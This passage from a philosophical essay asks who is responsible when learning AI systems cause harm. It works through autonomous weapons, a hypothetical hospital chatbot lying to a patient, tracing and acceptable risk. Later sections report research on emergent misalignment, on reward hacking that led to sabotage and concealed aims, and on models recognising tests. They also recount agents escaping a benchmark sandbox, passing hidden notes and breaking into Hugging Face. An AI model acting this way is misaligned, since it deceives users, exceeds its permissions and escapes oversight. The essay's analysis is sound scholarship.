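Much therefore depends on what makes an end the system's own. It might be enough that the system pursues the end and no one wrote it down, which is true of much learned behavior. Sparrow requires more of a fully autonomous agent, which must in some sense have chosen its ends by reasoning from its own experience. His aircraft may not meet this requirement. In the note about its reasons, he says that programmers might well give such a weapon objectives like preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale, and that these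 could lead to the bombing. In that case the ends came from the programmers, and the aircraft found a horrible way to serve them. The lie to Ruth may be similar. If training rewarded the system for keeping people safe, it lied to serve an end its designers wanted.

Other people can share the blame even when someone acts on ends that are fully his own. Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who slipped away from his post with three others and took part in murdering a fourteen-year-old girl and her family. Nobody ordered the murders, but Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and the army kept him in service. Schieman blames Green's superiors for keeping him, without blaming Green any less. He also argues that soldiers' ends are never strictly their own because they fight on behalf of a political community,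 which means that, by Sparrow's standard, no soldier has ever acted autonomously in war.

Sparrow later became more cautious about his responsibility argument. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he calls it controversial and suspects that it depends on a demanding notion of autonomy. He adds that some of the weapons then being planned would probably have no agency, and that people should arguably see them as transmitting their commanders' intentions.

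### Robillard's dilemma

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that autonomous weapons create no troubling responsibility gap, whether or not they are agents in the morally relevant sense. If a weapon is an agent, it bears responsibility in proportion to its autonomy. It would also have rights or interests, so reprogramming it or making it fight our wars could be a serious wrong. If it is not an agent, responsibility falls on the people involved, depending on what they knew or should have known and how far they could have acted otherwise. The only remaining cases are accidents nobody could have foreseen, which he considers morally no different from other unforeseeable equipment failures in war.

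In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, Robillard describes a weapon that is not an agent as a social institution in physical form. An office full of workers could follow the same decision procedure as the software, and it would make no moral difference which did. *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018) similarly treats these weapons as carrying out their programmers' targeting decisions. On this view, if the aircraft bombed the soldiers because prisoners are expensive to guard, we should ask who decided how much that expense should count.

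That works well when people set the weights themselves. It is less convincing for learned behavior, because the designers of a neural network may have made no decision that corresponds to what it later does. The hospital's designers chose a goal, the data and the tests, but it would be an exaggeration to say that any of them decided to tell Ruth that her friends had left.

The middle zone can be defended against Robillard's dilemma. He defines an agent as something that can guide itself by moral reasons, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests. Everything either fits this definition or doesn't, but something that doesn't fit isn't necessarily just carrying out someone else's decisions. For example, a ten-year-old who burns down a barn is not fully responsible for the fire, but his parents did not decide to burn the barn. Oimann takes a similar middle position, regarding autonomous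 weapons as more than tools but not as genuine moral agents. Robillard himself says that responsibility would be proportional to a weapon's autonomy, which also suggests that there are degrees between tool and moral agent.

Even so, Robillard is right to ask what the programmers and officers knew, what they should have known and what else they could have done. These questions apply whether or not the machine has ends of its own. The parents of the ten-year-old are partly to blame if they knew he liked to start fires and left him alone with matches. Sparrow needs the stronger claim that nobody else is responsible when the machine acts on its own ends, and showing that there is a middle zone does not establish it. Robillard also warns that belief in a gap gives designers an excuse not to examine their own part in a harm, a real danger if the gap is smaller than it seems.

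### Spreading responsibility along the chain of command

Sparrow considers the candidates for responsibility one at a time, but several people together shape how an army uses a weapon. Schulzke (2013) makes this reply in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*. A military hierarchy already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of those lower down. Schulzke argues that if autonomous weapons act as agents within the hierarchy, their creators and their civilian and military superiors are responsible for what the weapons do.

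In the bombing case, the programmers might answer for how the aircraft weighs the burden of taking prisoners. The officer might answer for sending it where enemy troops were likely to surrender, and a minister for approving it before anyone had tested how it responds to a white flag. None of them chose the massacre, but each made a decision that others can ask them to defend. (The legal responsibility of commanders and states is a separate matter.) In the hospital case, responsibility can be divided in a similar but looser way, among people ranging from the contractor's engineers to the manager who bought the system. This division works less well because the supervisory board never saw the contractor's choice of what to reward, and so could not set limits on it.

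Oimann doubts that hierarchy solves the problem. Commanders train their human soldiers, but mostly other people determine how an autonomous weapon behaves, so it is hard to say how much a commander should have known about it. The commander might be blamed merely because of her rank. Oimann also objects to solutions that hold someone responsible for the design, because people who believe in the gap are asking who is responsible for the killing itself.

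This last objection is too strong if the design was careless, since someone who builds a weapon carelessly can be to blame for the deaths it leads to. It is more convincing if the programmers, the officer and the minister all took proper care. The soldiers' relatives could then use Schulzke's hierarchy to work out whom to ask for an explanation, but it would not by itself give them a reason to blame anyone.

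## Does a designer have to foresee the particular act to be responsible for it?

Matthias excuses designers because they cannot predict the particular acts of a learning machine. The main reply is that they can be responsible without predicting them. A roofer who throws old tiles into the street without looking cannot tell which passer-by he will hit, or whether he will hit anyone, but nobody would accept that as an excuse if he hit someone. He knew what kind of accident his way of working could cause, and he could easily have worked differently. On this view, the designers of the hospital's system can be to blame for its lie to Ruth if they had reason to expect it would lie to patients and did too little about it.

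People already assign responsibility for the actions of things they set going but do not directly control, such as police dogs, which Köhler compares with AI systems. A learning machine could undermine this practice if its designers did not help cause the harm, or if they could not know what they were causing. It is hard to deny that the hospital's designers helped cause the lie, since they built the system and kept it running, so the dispute is mostly about what they could know.

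### Recklessness, negligence and tracing

Someone is reckless if she knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Suppose the hospital's testers had found three lies in 10,000 conversations, and a manager released the system unchanged because the launch date was close. She would have known that the system would lie to patients like Ruth, probably a few hundred times a month, even though she could not have known that Ruth would be one of them.

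Someone is negligent if she is unaware of a risk that reasonable care would have revealed. Suppose instead that the testers asked the system only about medicines and appointments, although anyone could have guessed that lonely patients would talk to it about their friends. A clean result would have been weak evidence about conversations like Ruth's. Negligence probably matters more than recklessness for learning systems, because designers can often say truthfully that they didn't know about a risk.

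Tracing deals with people who have lost control by the time the harm happens. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on his way home because his reflexes are too slow to avoid her. He is still responsible, because he had control earlier, when he chose to drink, and it is common knowledge that alcohol impairs driving. So tracing requires that the person controlled the earlier choice and could reasonably have expected what might result from it.

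Dan both drank and drove, but in the hospital case the designers made the earlier choices and the system told the lie. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that responsibility can be traced from one agent's act to another agent's earlier choice, since someone who sabotages a stranger's car may well be responsible for the crash. They call designers, manufacturers and regulators the "enablers" of a machine and argue that enablers can be indirectly to blame for what it does. They suggest that people tend to miss this because the enablers are usually nowhere near the accident.

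According to Flummer (2016), *In Defense of Tracing*, the philosopher Matt King argues that tracing is unnecessary because recklessness or negligence fully explains why people like Dan are responsible. The two accounts will usually lead to the same conclusion about the hospital. If a designer released the system carelessly, she was reckless or negligent, and if she released it carefully, there is no earlier fault to trace her responsibility back to. Both accounts require us to ask what she knew, or should have known, when she released it.

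### What 10,000 clean conversations show

In the original case the designers found no lies in 10,000 test conversations. Suppose the system lies at random in some fraction *p* of its conversations. The chance that any one conversation contains no lie is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all 10,000 contain none is (1 − *p*)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, the designers would have found a lie at least 95% of the time, which is why statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound. The system holds a million conversations a month, so at that rate it would lie in about 300 of them.

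| True rate of lies | Chance of a clean test | Expected lies in a month | Chance of at least one lie in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 5% | 300 | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The true rate may be far below this bound. But even if the system lies on average only once in a million conversations, there is a 63% chance of at least one lie in any given month, and a lie at some point in the year is nearly certain. To be 95% confident that the chance of a lie in any given month was below 5%, the designers would need almost 60 million test conversations without a lie, nearly five years' worth of the hospital's traffic.

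These figures also depend on the test conversations resembling the real ones and on the testers recognizing lies. A tester could easily miss a lie such as the statement that five people have left a support group, which doesn't look false unless the tester knows who was in the group. If the testers missed some lies, the true rate could be above the bound.

Even rare cases matter in practice for AI companies because their systems handle so many messages. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages to ChatGPT indicate psychosis or mania in the user, which is about two million of the more than 20 billion messages sent each week. The estimate measures users' condition, not harm that the chatbot did to them, but a company that knows the figure has reason to expect such users.

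People don't need a guarantee of safety or of harm to have a reason to take care, though Matthias dismisses statistics of this kind because they don't guarantee against errors. If designers know that their system lies once in 100,000 conversations, they can be practically certain that it will lie to a patient this month. They don't know which patient, but it is hard to see why that should matter.

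But the arithmetic also gives the designers a defense. At a million conversations a month, the designers of almost any system that talks can foresee that it will tell some patient something false, however carefully they built it. If foreseeing this were enough for blame, everyone who released a widely used system would be blameworthy, and blame would no longer distinguish careful designers from careless ones. Statistical foresight can satisfy the knowledge condition, but whether the designers did wrong depends on whether the risk was acceptable.

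### Acceptable risk

Simpson and Müller approach this question through engineering. They use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be, given what it is worth, what more reliability would cost, and who will suffer if it fails. If a bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, but if someone drove a seven-ton truck over a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is. If the bridge collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

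Their example of a drug is closer to the hospital case. Mefloquine protects people against malaria but can cause hallucinations. Suppose no more than one patient in 1,000 ought to suffer them. One man's hallucinations don't show whether the drug is reliable enough, because that depends on the rate among everyone who took it. Simpson and Müller say the company is responsible for the hallucinations, and may owe compensation, because it sells a product it knows can do serious harm. But it is not to blame if the product is as reliable as it ought to be. They call this a "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap."

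By the same reasoning, the lie to Ruth does not by itself show that the designers did anything wrong. To show that, she would need to know how often the system lies and what it would have taken to make it lie less. The contractor has this information and she does not, which puts her in a weak position.

Simpson and Müller hold that autonomous weapons are reliable enough only if civilians face less risk from them than from an army of human soldiers, and the risk is as low as technology can make it. Applied to the hospital, this would mean that the system tells patients fewer lies than staff would, and as few as its designers can manage. The second requirement is demanding, because a contractor that could have halved the lies with another month's work would fail it, even if its system already lied less than the average receptionist.

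The comparison with staff fits a constraint rather badly. People who believe in a constraint against lying do not usually think a lie is permissible as long as there are fewer lies than before. Simpson and Müller are aware of this kind of worry, and as well as counting total deaths, they argue that each civilian must be able to accept the policy because it makes each of them safer. In their view, a robot that then kills a civilian by mistake infringes her right not to be attacked but does not violate it. This is less clear for a lie, because a patient may object to the lie however much it improved her odds.

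Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that when an autonomous machine does harm, either the harm is blameless or the people who designed, built or regulated the machine are indirectly to blame. They think the real problem is a "control gap." Moral control, in their sense, is the ability to notice moral reasons and act on them. A machine may lack this ability, but its makers should build it to behave as if it had enough of it. There is a control gap when the machine falls short of that standard.

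In practice, the test is whether people were exposed to an unacceptable risk. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks compare the drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. The harm may be equally terrible, but only the drunk driver exposed others to an unacceptable risk. The hospital's system would have a control gap if it exposed patients to an unacceptable risk of lies, and its makers would have a duty to close the gap even if the system had not yet lied to anyone. This usefully shifts attention to what designers should do before release.

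Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent, because they define a gap as a case where blame is fitting although nobody can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there cannot be a reason to do the impossible. This argument works against gaps defined this way, but believers in the gap can make the weaker claim that blame seems called for, because we would blame a human who did the same. They reply that a machine without moral understanding is more like a young child than an adult, and that we don't find it troubling when nobody blames a young child. That is a fair reply about the machine, but it leaves open how many harms remain for which nobody is to blame.

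They are close to Simpson and Müller on that question. Both pairs of philosophers blame people who impose unacceptable risks, and both accept that acceptable risks will still lead to some harms for which no one is to blame. The disagreement seems to be mostly about what to call these harms, which one pair describes as a gap in blameworthiness and the other as blameless accidents.

### Hilbert's layers of intention

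Hilbert looks for responsibility in the way that people build learning systems. Every such system starts from an objective, a formula for what counts as a good result, and somebody chooses it before any learning begins. In one common method the objective is to predict the next word of a text, and in another it is to earn high marks from human judges. Even "unsupervised" learning, in which nobody labels the data, has an objective that a researcher selected. Hilbert then adds four further layers of human choice:

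- In training, the developer selects the data, designs the network and decides what feedback it will get.
- In deployment, a company (often a different one) decides who will use the system, for what purpose and with what safeguards.
- In use, a person writes the prompts, sometimes with the aim of getting a harmful answer.
- In oversight, the operator and the users watch for harm and correct it, or fail to.

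He compares this to a village raising a child, in which everyone has a duty of care. For each layer, he asks whether the choice belongs to that party, whether it caused the harm and made it foreseeable, and how much of the responsibility the party should bear. In the hospital case, the contractor would be responsible for the objective and the training, and the hospital for letting patients use the system unsupervised. Ruth would not be responsible, since she asked an honest question. Both organizations would have to explain who was reading the conversations afterward.

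Hilbert compares AI developers with the makers of dice to explain how someone can be responsible for an unpredictable result. If a die can land only one way, its maker knew the result of every throw. The maker of a fair die chose the odds but not the result of any particular throw. Suppose that the same number coming up five times in a row causes damage. The chance of this in any five throws is 1 in 1,296, or about 0.08%. (Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is the chance for one particular number.) The maker cannot predict when it will happen, but in a million sets of five throws it will happen about 770 times. The maker could have warned users or sold a different die.

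In this comparison, a large language model is a die with an astronomical number of sides. Its developers shaped the odds through their choice of data and training, but they did not choose the words that any particular user receives. Hilbert concludes that this reduces their culpability but does not remove it. He grades culpability as American criminal law often does, from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence.

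The comparison shows what is wrong with Matthias's treatment of statistics. But the maker of a die can work out the odds from its shape and list every possible result, whereas the hospital's designers have to estimate the odds by testing and cannot list everything the system might say. The comparison therefore helps most with harms that someone had already thought of.

Hilbert also makes the bolder claim that the chain of human intention behind an AI system's output is never broken, "only more or less attenuated." He applies this even to a 2026 incident in which an AI agent broke into another company's systems to score better on a test. He thinks the chain would break only if a system could replace its own objective with goals that derive from no human input, which no existing system can do. If he is right, Sparrow's aircraft remains hypothetical, because today's systems do not have ends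 that are theirs alone, but it does not follow that anyone is to blame for what they learn.

One problem, which Porter (2021) points out in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, is that a person who chooses to cause one thing does not thereby choose what that thing goes on to cause. A host who opens a window and lets in a wasp has not chosen for it to sting a guest. Hilbert appeals to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people intend the means they take to their ends. But the designers did not use the lie to Ruth as a means to anything, and if it was a means to her safety, the system used it.

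A chain of intentions is also too easy to find. The fraudster's schoolteachers intended him to read and write, and the phone company intended to connect his calls. They are all involved in his frauds in some sense, but none of them is at fault. Someone's involvement may be a reason to question them, but we need to know more before we blame them.

Sometimes the choice of objective is at fault. Hilbert describes an algorithm that helped American health systems decide which patients should get extra care. Its designers had it predict past costs instead of medical need, which biased access to care against Black patients. Someone could have questioned that objective before training began. The same criticism would apply to the hospital's designers if their scoring program gave high marks to any answer that reassured patients. But they could choose a good objective, with a program that took marks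 off for every falsehood they knew how to detect, and the system could still learn to lie in a few rare situations.

Hilbert in fact asks for more than a chain of intentions. He says that liability requires human choices to have made this category of output a foreseeable risk. With that condition his view is plausible, but foreseeability and care then decide who is to blame, and the chain mainly identifies the people whose care we should examine. That is still valuable, since it makes it harder for each of them to say that honesty was someone else's department. (Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI.)

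Oversight may be the most important layer for the hospital. Before release, the designers could say that they had seen no sign of lying in 10,000 conversations. After the first patient complains, they can no longer say this, and leaving the system running is a new choice.

### Earlier choices that gave no warning

In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) raises an objection that applies to blaming designers for their earlier choices. When people make the earlier choice, they may have no reason to expect the later result. In one of his cases, a fifteen-year-old called Jeff notices that rude boys are popular with girls and trains himself to be rude. Decades later, rudeness is second nature to him, and as a manager he cruelly dismisses a group of long-time employees. He seems responsible for this. But if he can no longer help being rude, we have to trace his responsibility back to the choice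 he made at fifteen, when he could not have foreseen that he would dismiss anyone. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, refine the knowledge condition for responsibility, or accept that people are responsible less often than we suppose.

Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff did not need to foresee the dismissals. It is enough that he could have foreseen that the character he was acquiring would lead him to treat some people badly. They also doubt that an ordinary rude person is unable to behave better. In *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*, Timpe (2011) likewise argues that tracing looks much less troublesome once we think harder about what the knowledge condition requires.

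The reply is convincing for Jeff because he was practicing the same thing that later did the harm. It is less convincing when the harm is of a different kind from anything the person was trying to produce. For example, an engineer might have written the hospital's scoring program years earlier, for a system that reminds people to take their tablets. She gave high marks to calm and friendly wording, which was harmless there. A colleague later reused the program for the advice system, where patients' questions can have unwelcome answers, and the system learned to give comforting falsehoods because they scored well. The engineer controlled her choice but had no reason to expect falsehoods. She could perhaps have foreseen that something might go wrong if other people reused her work, but that is too vague for her to know what to guard against.

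Tracing the lie back to her fails, as Vargas would predict. But her colleague knew about the new purpose and could have asked whether the old marks still made sense. In such cases the objection only shifts the blame to a later choice. Fischer and Tognazzini argue similarly about another of Vargas's examples. After a few beers at a football game, Ruben goes home, throws his small niece into the air as he always does, and drops her. He could not have foreseen this when he bought the beer. But throwing a child into the air is always risky, so we need to trace his responsibility back only to the throw.

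For designers, the decision to release the system corresponds to the throw. They make it after training and testing, when they know more than before. Someone must have made that decision, even if many earlier ones were innocent. This makes tracing easier for AI systems than for people like Jeff, whose character nobody tested before he started work.

### Harms that nobody could have been expected to foresee

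Porter's thesis is about the cases that are hardest for all these replies. Porter counts harms within a known and accepted error rate as foreseen, even if nobody wanted them. By this standard, the lie to Ruth was foreseen if the designers knew roughly how often the system lied and released it anyway. Other harms surprise everyone even though nobody was negligent. They may result from an honest mistake, an accident, an error that careful people overlooked, or an unplanned interaction between parts of the system.

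In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses a robot that helps elderly residents stand up and adapts to each person's preferences. Its developers worked with physical therapists to make it safe. A resident called Tom expresses his wishes in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The combination makes the robot pull too fast and too hard, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

Nobody could have predicted the part the lawnmower played. But as with Matthias's robot dog, the injury is less surprising than its cause, because any machine that lifts people might pull too hard. Unforeseeable kinds of harm may therefore be rarer than lists of surprising accidents make them seem.

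Porter argues that people who delegate a task to a machine must answer for what it does, even when a harm really was unforeseeable. These people include those who designed and approved the machine and those who put it to use. Porter regards their responsibility as an exception to the usual control and knowledge conditions. It does not by itself mean they are to blame, but they are if they were negligent or if their purpose did not justify imposing the risk on others. The second ground can apply even after excellent testing. If the hospital brought in the advice system only to save on salaries, and patients gained nothing from it, Ruth could object to having borne any risk at all.

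One could go further and say that the designers did the harm themselves, unintentionally, as Ruben unintentionally dropped his niece, rather than only building a machine that caused it. But this fits awkwardly with a rule against lying, because a person cannot lie by accident. At most, the designers unintentionally misled Ruth. Whether they are to blame for that still depends on the risks they took, as it does for Ruben.

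Step 1 of the argument about designers is therefore false as a general claim. Designers can be to blame for learned behavior if they had reason to expect behavior of that kind and failed to take reasonable care, even if they could not predict any sentence the system would produce.

Some designers are still blameless. Suppose the hospital's designers tested the system on the conversations patients were likely to have, corrected the faults they found and warned patients that it might say false things. Suppose also that they monitored it after release, and that it did patients a great deal of good. They would still have known that it would probably lie sooner or later. But they would have done everything one could reasonably ask of them, so they would not be to blame when it lied to Ruth.

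Designers are also not to blame when nobody had reason to expect even the kind of harm that occurred. Suppose everything the system says is true, but patients gradually pick up its calm way of describing pain, and their doctors begin to take their symptoms less seriously. It would be harsh to say that the designers should have tested for this. But after the hospital had reported the problem, anyone who built such a system would have reason to look for it and could no longer plead ignorance.

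## How much of what AI systems learn can their developers foresee and control?

Whether designers had reason to expect a kind of behavior and could have prevented it depends partly on the systems they build, which have changed a good deal since Matthias wrote in 2004. He imagined a machine that keeps learning after its maker has sold it and whose workings nobody can read. Many of today's chatbots do not keep learning after release, and their workings, though still largely unreadable, are less so than they used to be.

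### Learning after release

Many language models, the programs behind chatbots, stop learning when their training ends. Their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, stay the same however many people use them, until the developer releases a new version. As with the hospital's system, the developer can therefore test the same model that people will use. If a conversation goes wrong, the developer can also rerun it hundreds of times to find out how often the model gives the same bad answer.

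The same weights can still produce different behavior in a different context. A model's context is all the text it is working from, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has looked up. Some products also have a memory, which saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the context of later ones. Suppose the hospital's advice system had such a memory, and after a month it had noted that bad news upsets Ruth and makes her skip appointments. The designers tested the same weights, but only in conversations with people the system had no notes on. With the notes on Ruth in its context, the system might be far more likely to tell her a comforting falsehood.

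Long tasks bring back even more of Matthias's problem. A model working as an agent takes a series of actions toward a goal, and the result of each becomes part of the context for the next. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of a break-in by its own agents, describes how the agents found places to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had set them up to work separately. One agent held back from running code on another company's systems because it had no permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and went ahead. Testing each agent alone would not have revealed that behavior.

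Developers can read and delete such notes, which is hard to do with an elevator's parameters. OpenAI's engineers did delete the notes, but only as a side effect of rebuilding the service that held them, and before they understood what the notes were for. By July 8, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuilt service, agents had started a new message board.

Control also depends on where a model runs. OpenAI kept the model behind most of the break-in on its own computers, so it could shut the model down afterward. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this option because anyone can copy them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a harmless case. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, tried to analyze the break-in with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It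 then ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. GLM-5.2's developer could not supervise this use and could not have stopped an attacker from doing the same.

### Reading a network from the inside

Matthias thought that designers could learn about a finished neural network only by testing it. Interpretability researchers try to learn more by studying what happens inside the network. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain a network fully by breaking it down into understandable parts and showing how they work together to produce its behavior. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that a complete account has proven difficult, and that the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

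One long-standing difficulty is that a single neuron often seems to do several unrelated jobs. The most famous example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks run out of neurons and pack unrelated things into the same ones. If so, people have to train a second network to untangle the first, and they then study only an approximation of the original.

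Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this evidence because weak tools and flaws in the design of early networks made the neurons look more tangled than they were. Almost no neurons in the last layer of one well-known image network were easy to interpret, but with an improved design 99 to 100% of them are. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, someone who knows what each neuron responds to may still be unable to predict what billions of them will do together in a new conversation.

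Researchers have made further progress in partly reading a model's internal activity. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model. One copy learns to describe a snapshot of the original model's internal activity in words, and the other learns to rebuild the snapshot from those words alone. If the rebuilt snapshot is close to the real one, the description must have carried much of the information in it. The training does not directly reward accurate or readable descriptions, so the researchers check them with other methods. When they used the technique to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model apparently represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

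That finding is a problem for the hospital's designers, because their 10,000 clean conversations put an upper limit on how often the system lies to patients only if it behaves the same way with patients as in tests. A system that recognizes tests and is more honest in them could pass all 10,000 and still lie to patients often. The designers could use a tool of this kind to look for signs that their system recognizes tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published their training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models, so this option isn't limited to the largest companies.

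Anthropic now bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on such techniques, although Lindsey says the techniques are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defense. They are increasingly needed because developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, and that reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

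Opacity therefore still limits what designers can foresee, but it is a weaker excuse than it was in 2004, because designers can now be expected to know what they could have found out with the available tools.

### Training that changes more than it should

A developer may know exactly what is in the training data and still not know what a model will learn from it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the reply supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were malicious or otherwise alarming, including some that said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

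Training on secure code did not have the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class, so the flaws alone were not the cause. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip a flaw into someone's code without telling them.

Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Testers who did not know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong with it. Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a list of possible results and asked how surprising each would be. These researchers found the actual results very surprising, which is strong evidence that even experts did not foresee this kind of behavior.

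MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied reward hacking, a fault in ordinary training where a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The Anthropic team gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by trial and reward on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew it could cheat on. One way to cheat was to make the program quit early with a signal that counted as passing every test.

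The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the team had it work on code for a project to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the project 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear well behaved while hiding other aims.

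The team then tried several remedies. Ordinary safety training, which mostly used chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. A developer who tested it only in chats would have thought the problem solved. Safety training on more varied situations worked better, and so did preventing the cheating. The oddest remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. The model then cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90%. As in the computer security class, the model learned to do something that was permitted in its context.

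Both teams set up their experiments to bring out the effect, so the percentages don't show how often it occurs in products. The publication of their findings matters more for responsibility. Ignorance would have been a good excuse for a developer who trained a model on flawed code in 2024 and then found it giving malicious advice. It is a poor excuse now that the findings are public, just as a doctor can't plead ignorance of a side effect reported in journals last year. Later research may even make the effect partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training could help predict how badly it would answer them afterward.

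This is relevant to the hospital's designers even though they never trained their system on flawed code. Suppose they discovered during training that it earned high marks by claiming to have checked a patient's records when it had not. Before 2025, they might reasonably have corrected only that fault. Now they have reason to look for dishonesty on other subjects too, including those the scoring program never covered, such as who has left a support group.

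### The break-in at Hugging Face

Similar cheating harmed another company in July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company did not know whose system it was and had reported the break-in to law enforcement. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it never intended to release, were responsible. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the benchmark's answers.

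Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets there. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it had found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

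Accounts differ on how long the incident lasted. Hugging Face first wrote that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026), the company later said the agents had roamed the internet for more than four days and had been in its systems for about two and a half. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the public account changed because of new evidence. OpenAI's timeline starts much earlier, on May 12, when an agent in training left the first note for other agents, and runs to July 19, when agents were still breaking into OpenAI's systems.

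The incident's starting date matters for blame because OpenAI's staff had a few days to notice something new if it began in July, but two months if it began in May.

#### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

Some experts thought the agents had simply followed instructions. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, disagreed, saying that breaking into another firm's systems was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

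Woodward is right about the goal, since OpenAI told the models to find and exploit weaknesses, and Hobbhahn is right about the means. A student who breaks into the examiner's office is pursuing the goal her teachers set, but they didn't ask her to break in. The agents' written reasoning also suggests that they were not only obeying. Some noted that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized and carried on, while others refused to take part. Most already had the answers they needed, but had concluded from material online that the grader would require more. They were mistaken, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

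#### What OpenAI could have foreseen

OpenAI's fuller account in August makes it hard to maintain that no one could have expected the incident. The company came closest to that claim in July, when it called the incident "unprecedented," but an event can be the first of its kind and still be foreseeable. Reward hacking had been familiar for a decade, since researchers watched a program in a boat-racing game circle to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race. MacDiarmid and colleagues had published their findings eight months before the break-in. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from these 198. It is not very surprising that a persistent agent with an impossible task looks for other ways to get the answer.

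OpenAI also had direct warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI now says it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals. This was partly a problem of many hands, because the people who restarted the tests lacked knowledge that their colleagues had. That may excuse them as individuals, but it is hard to see what would excuse the company.

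Some of what the agents did was harder to predict. They combined several security flaws that nobody had known about, and they cooperated across tasks that OpenAI had kept separate. OpenAI thinks the cooperation spread from other training, in which it had taught agents to work together. That is another case of training that changed more than it should. The cooperation was easier to detect once it had begun, since OpenAI later found that unauthorized messages between agents had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model.

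#### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacks, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do, which is a reasonable purpose. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such tests were "totally normal" and that people had run them for years. But he also thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test environment off from the outside world.

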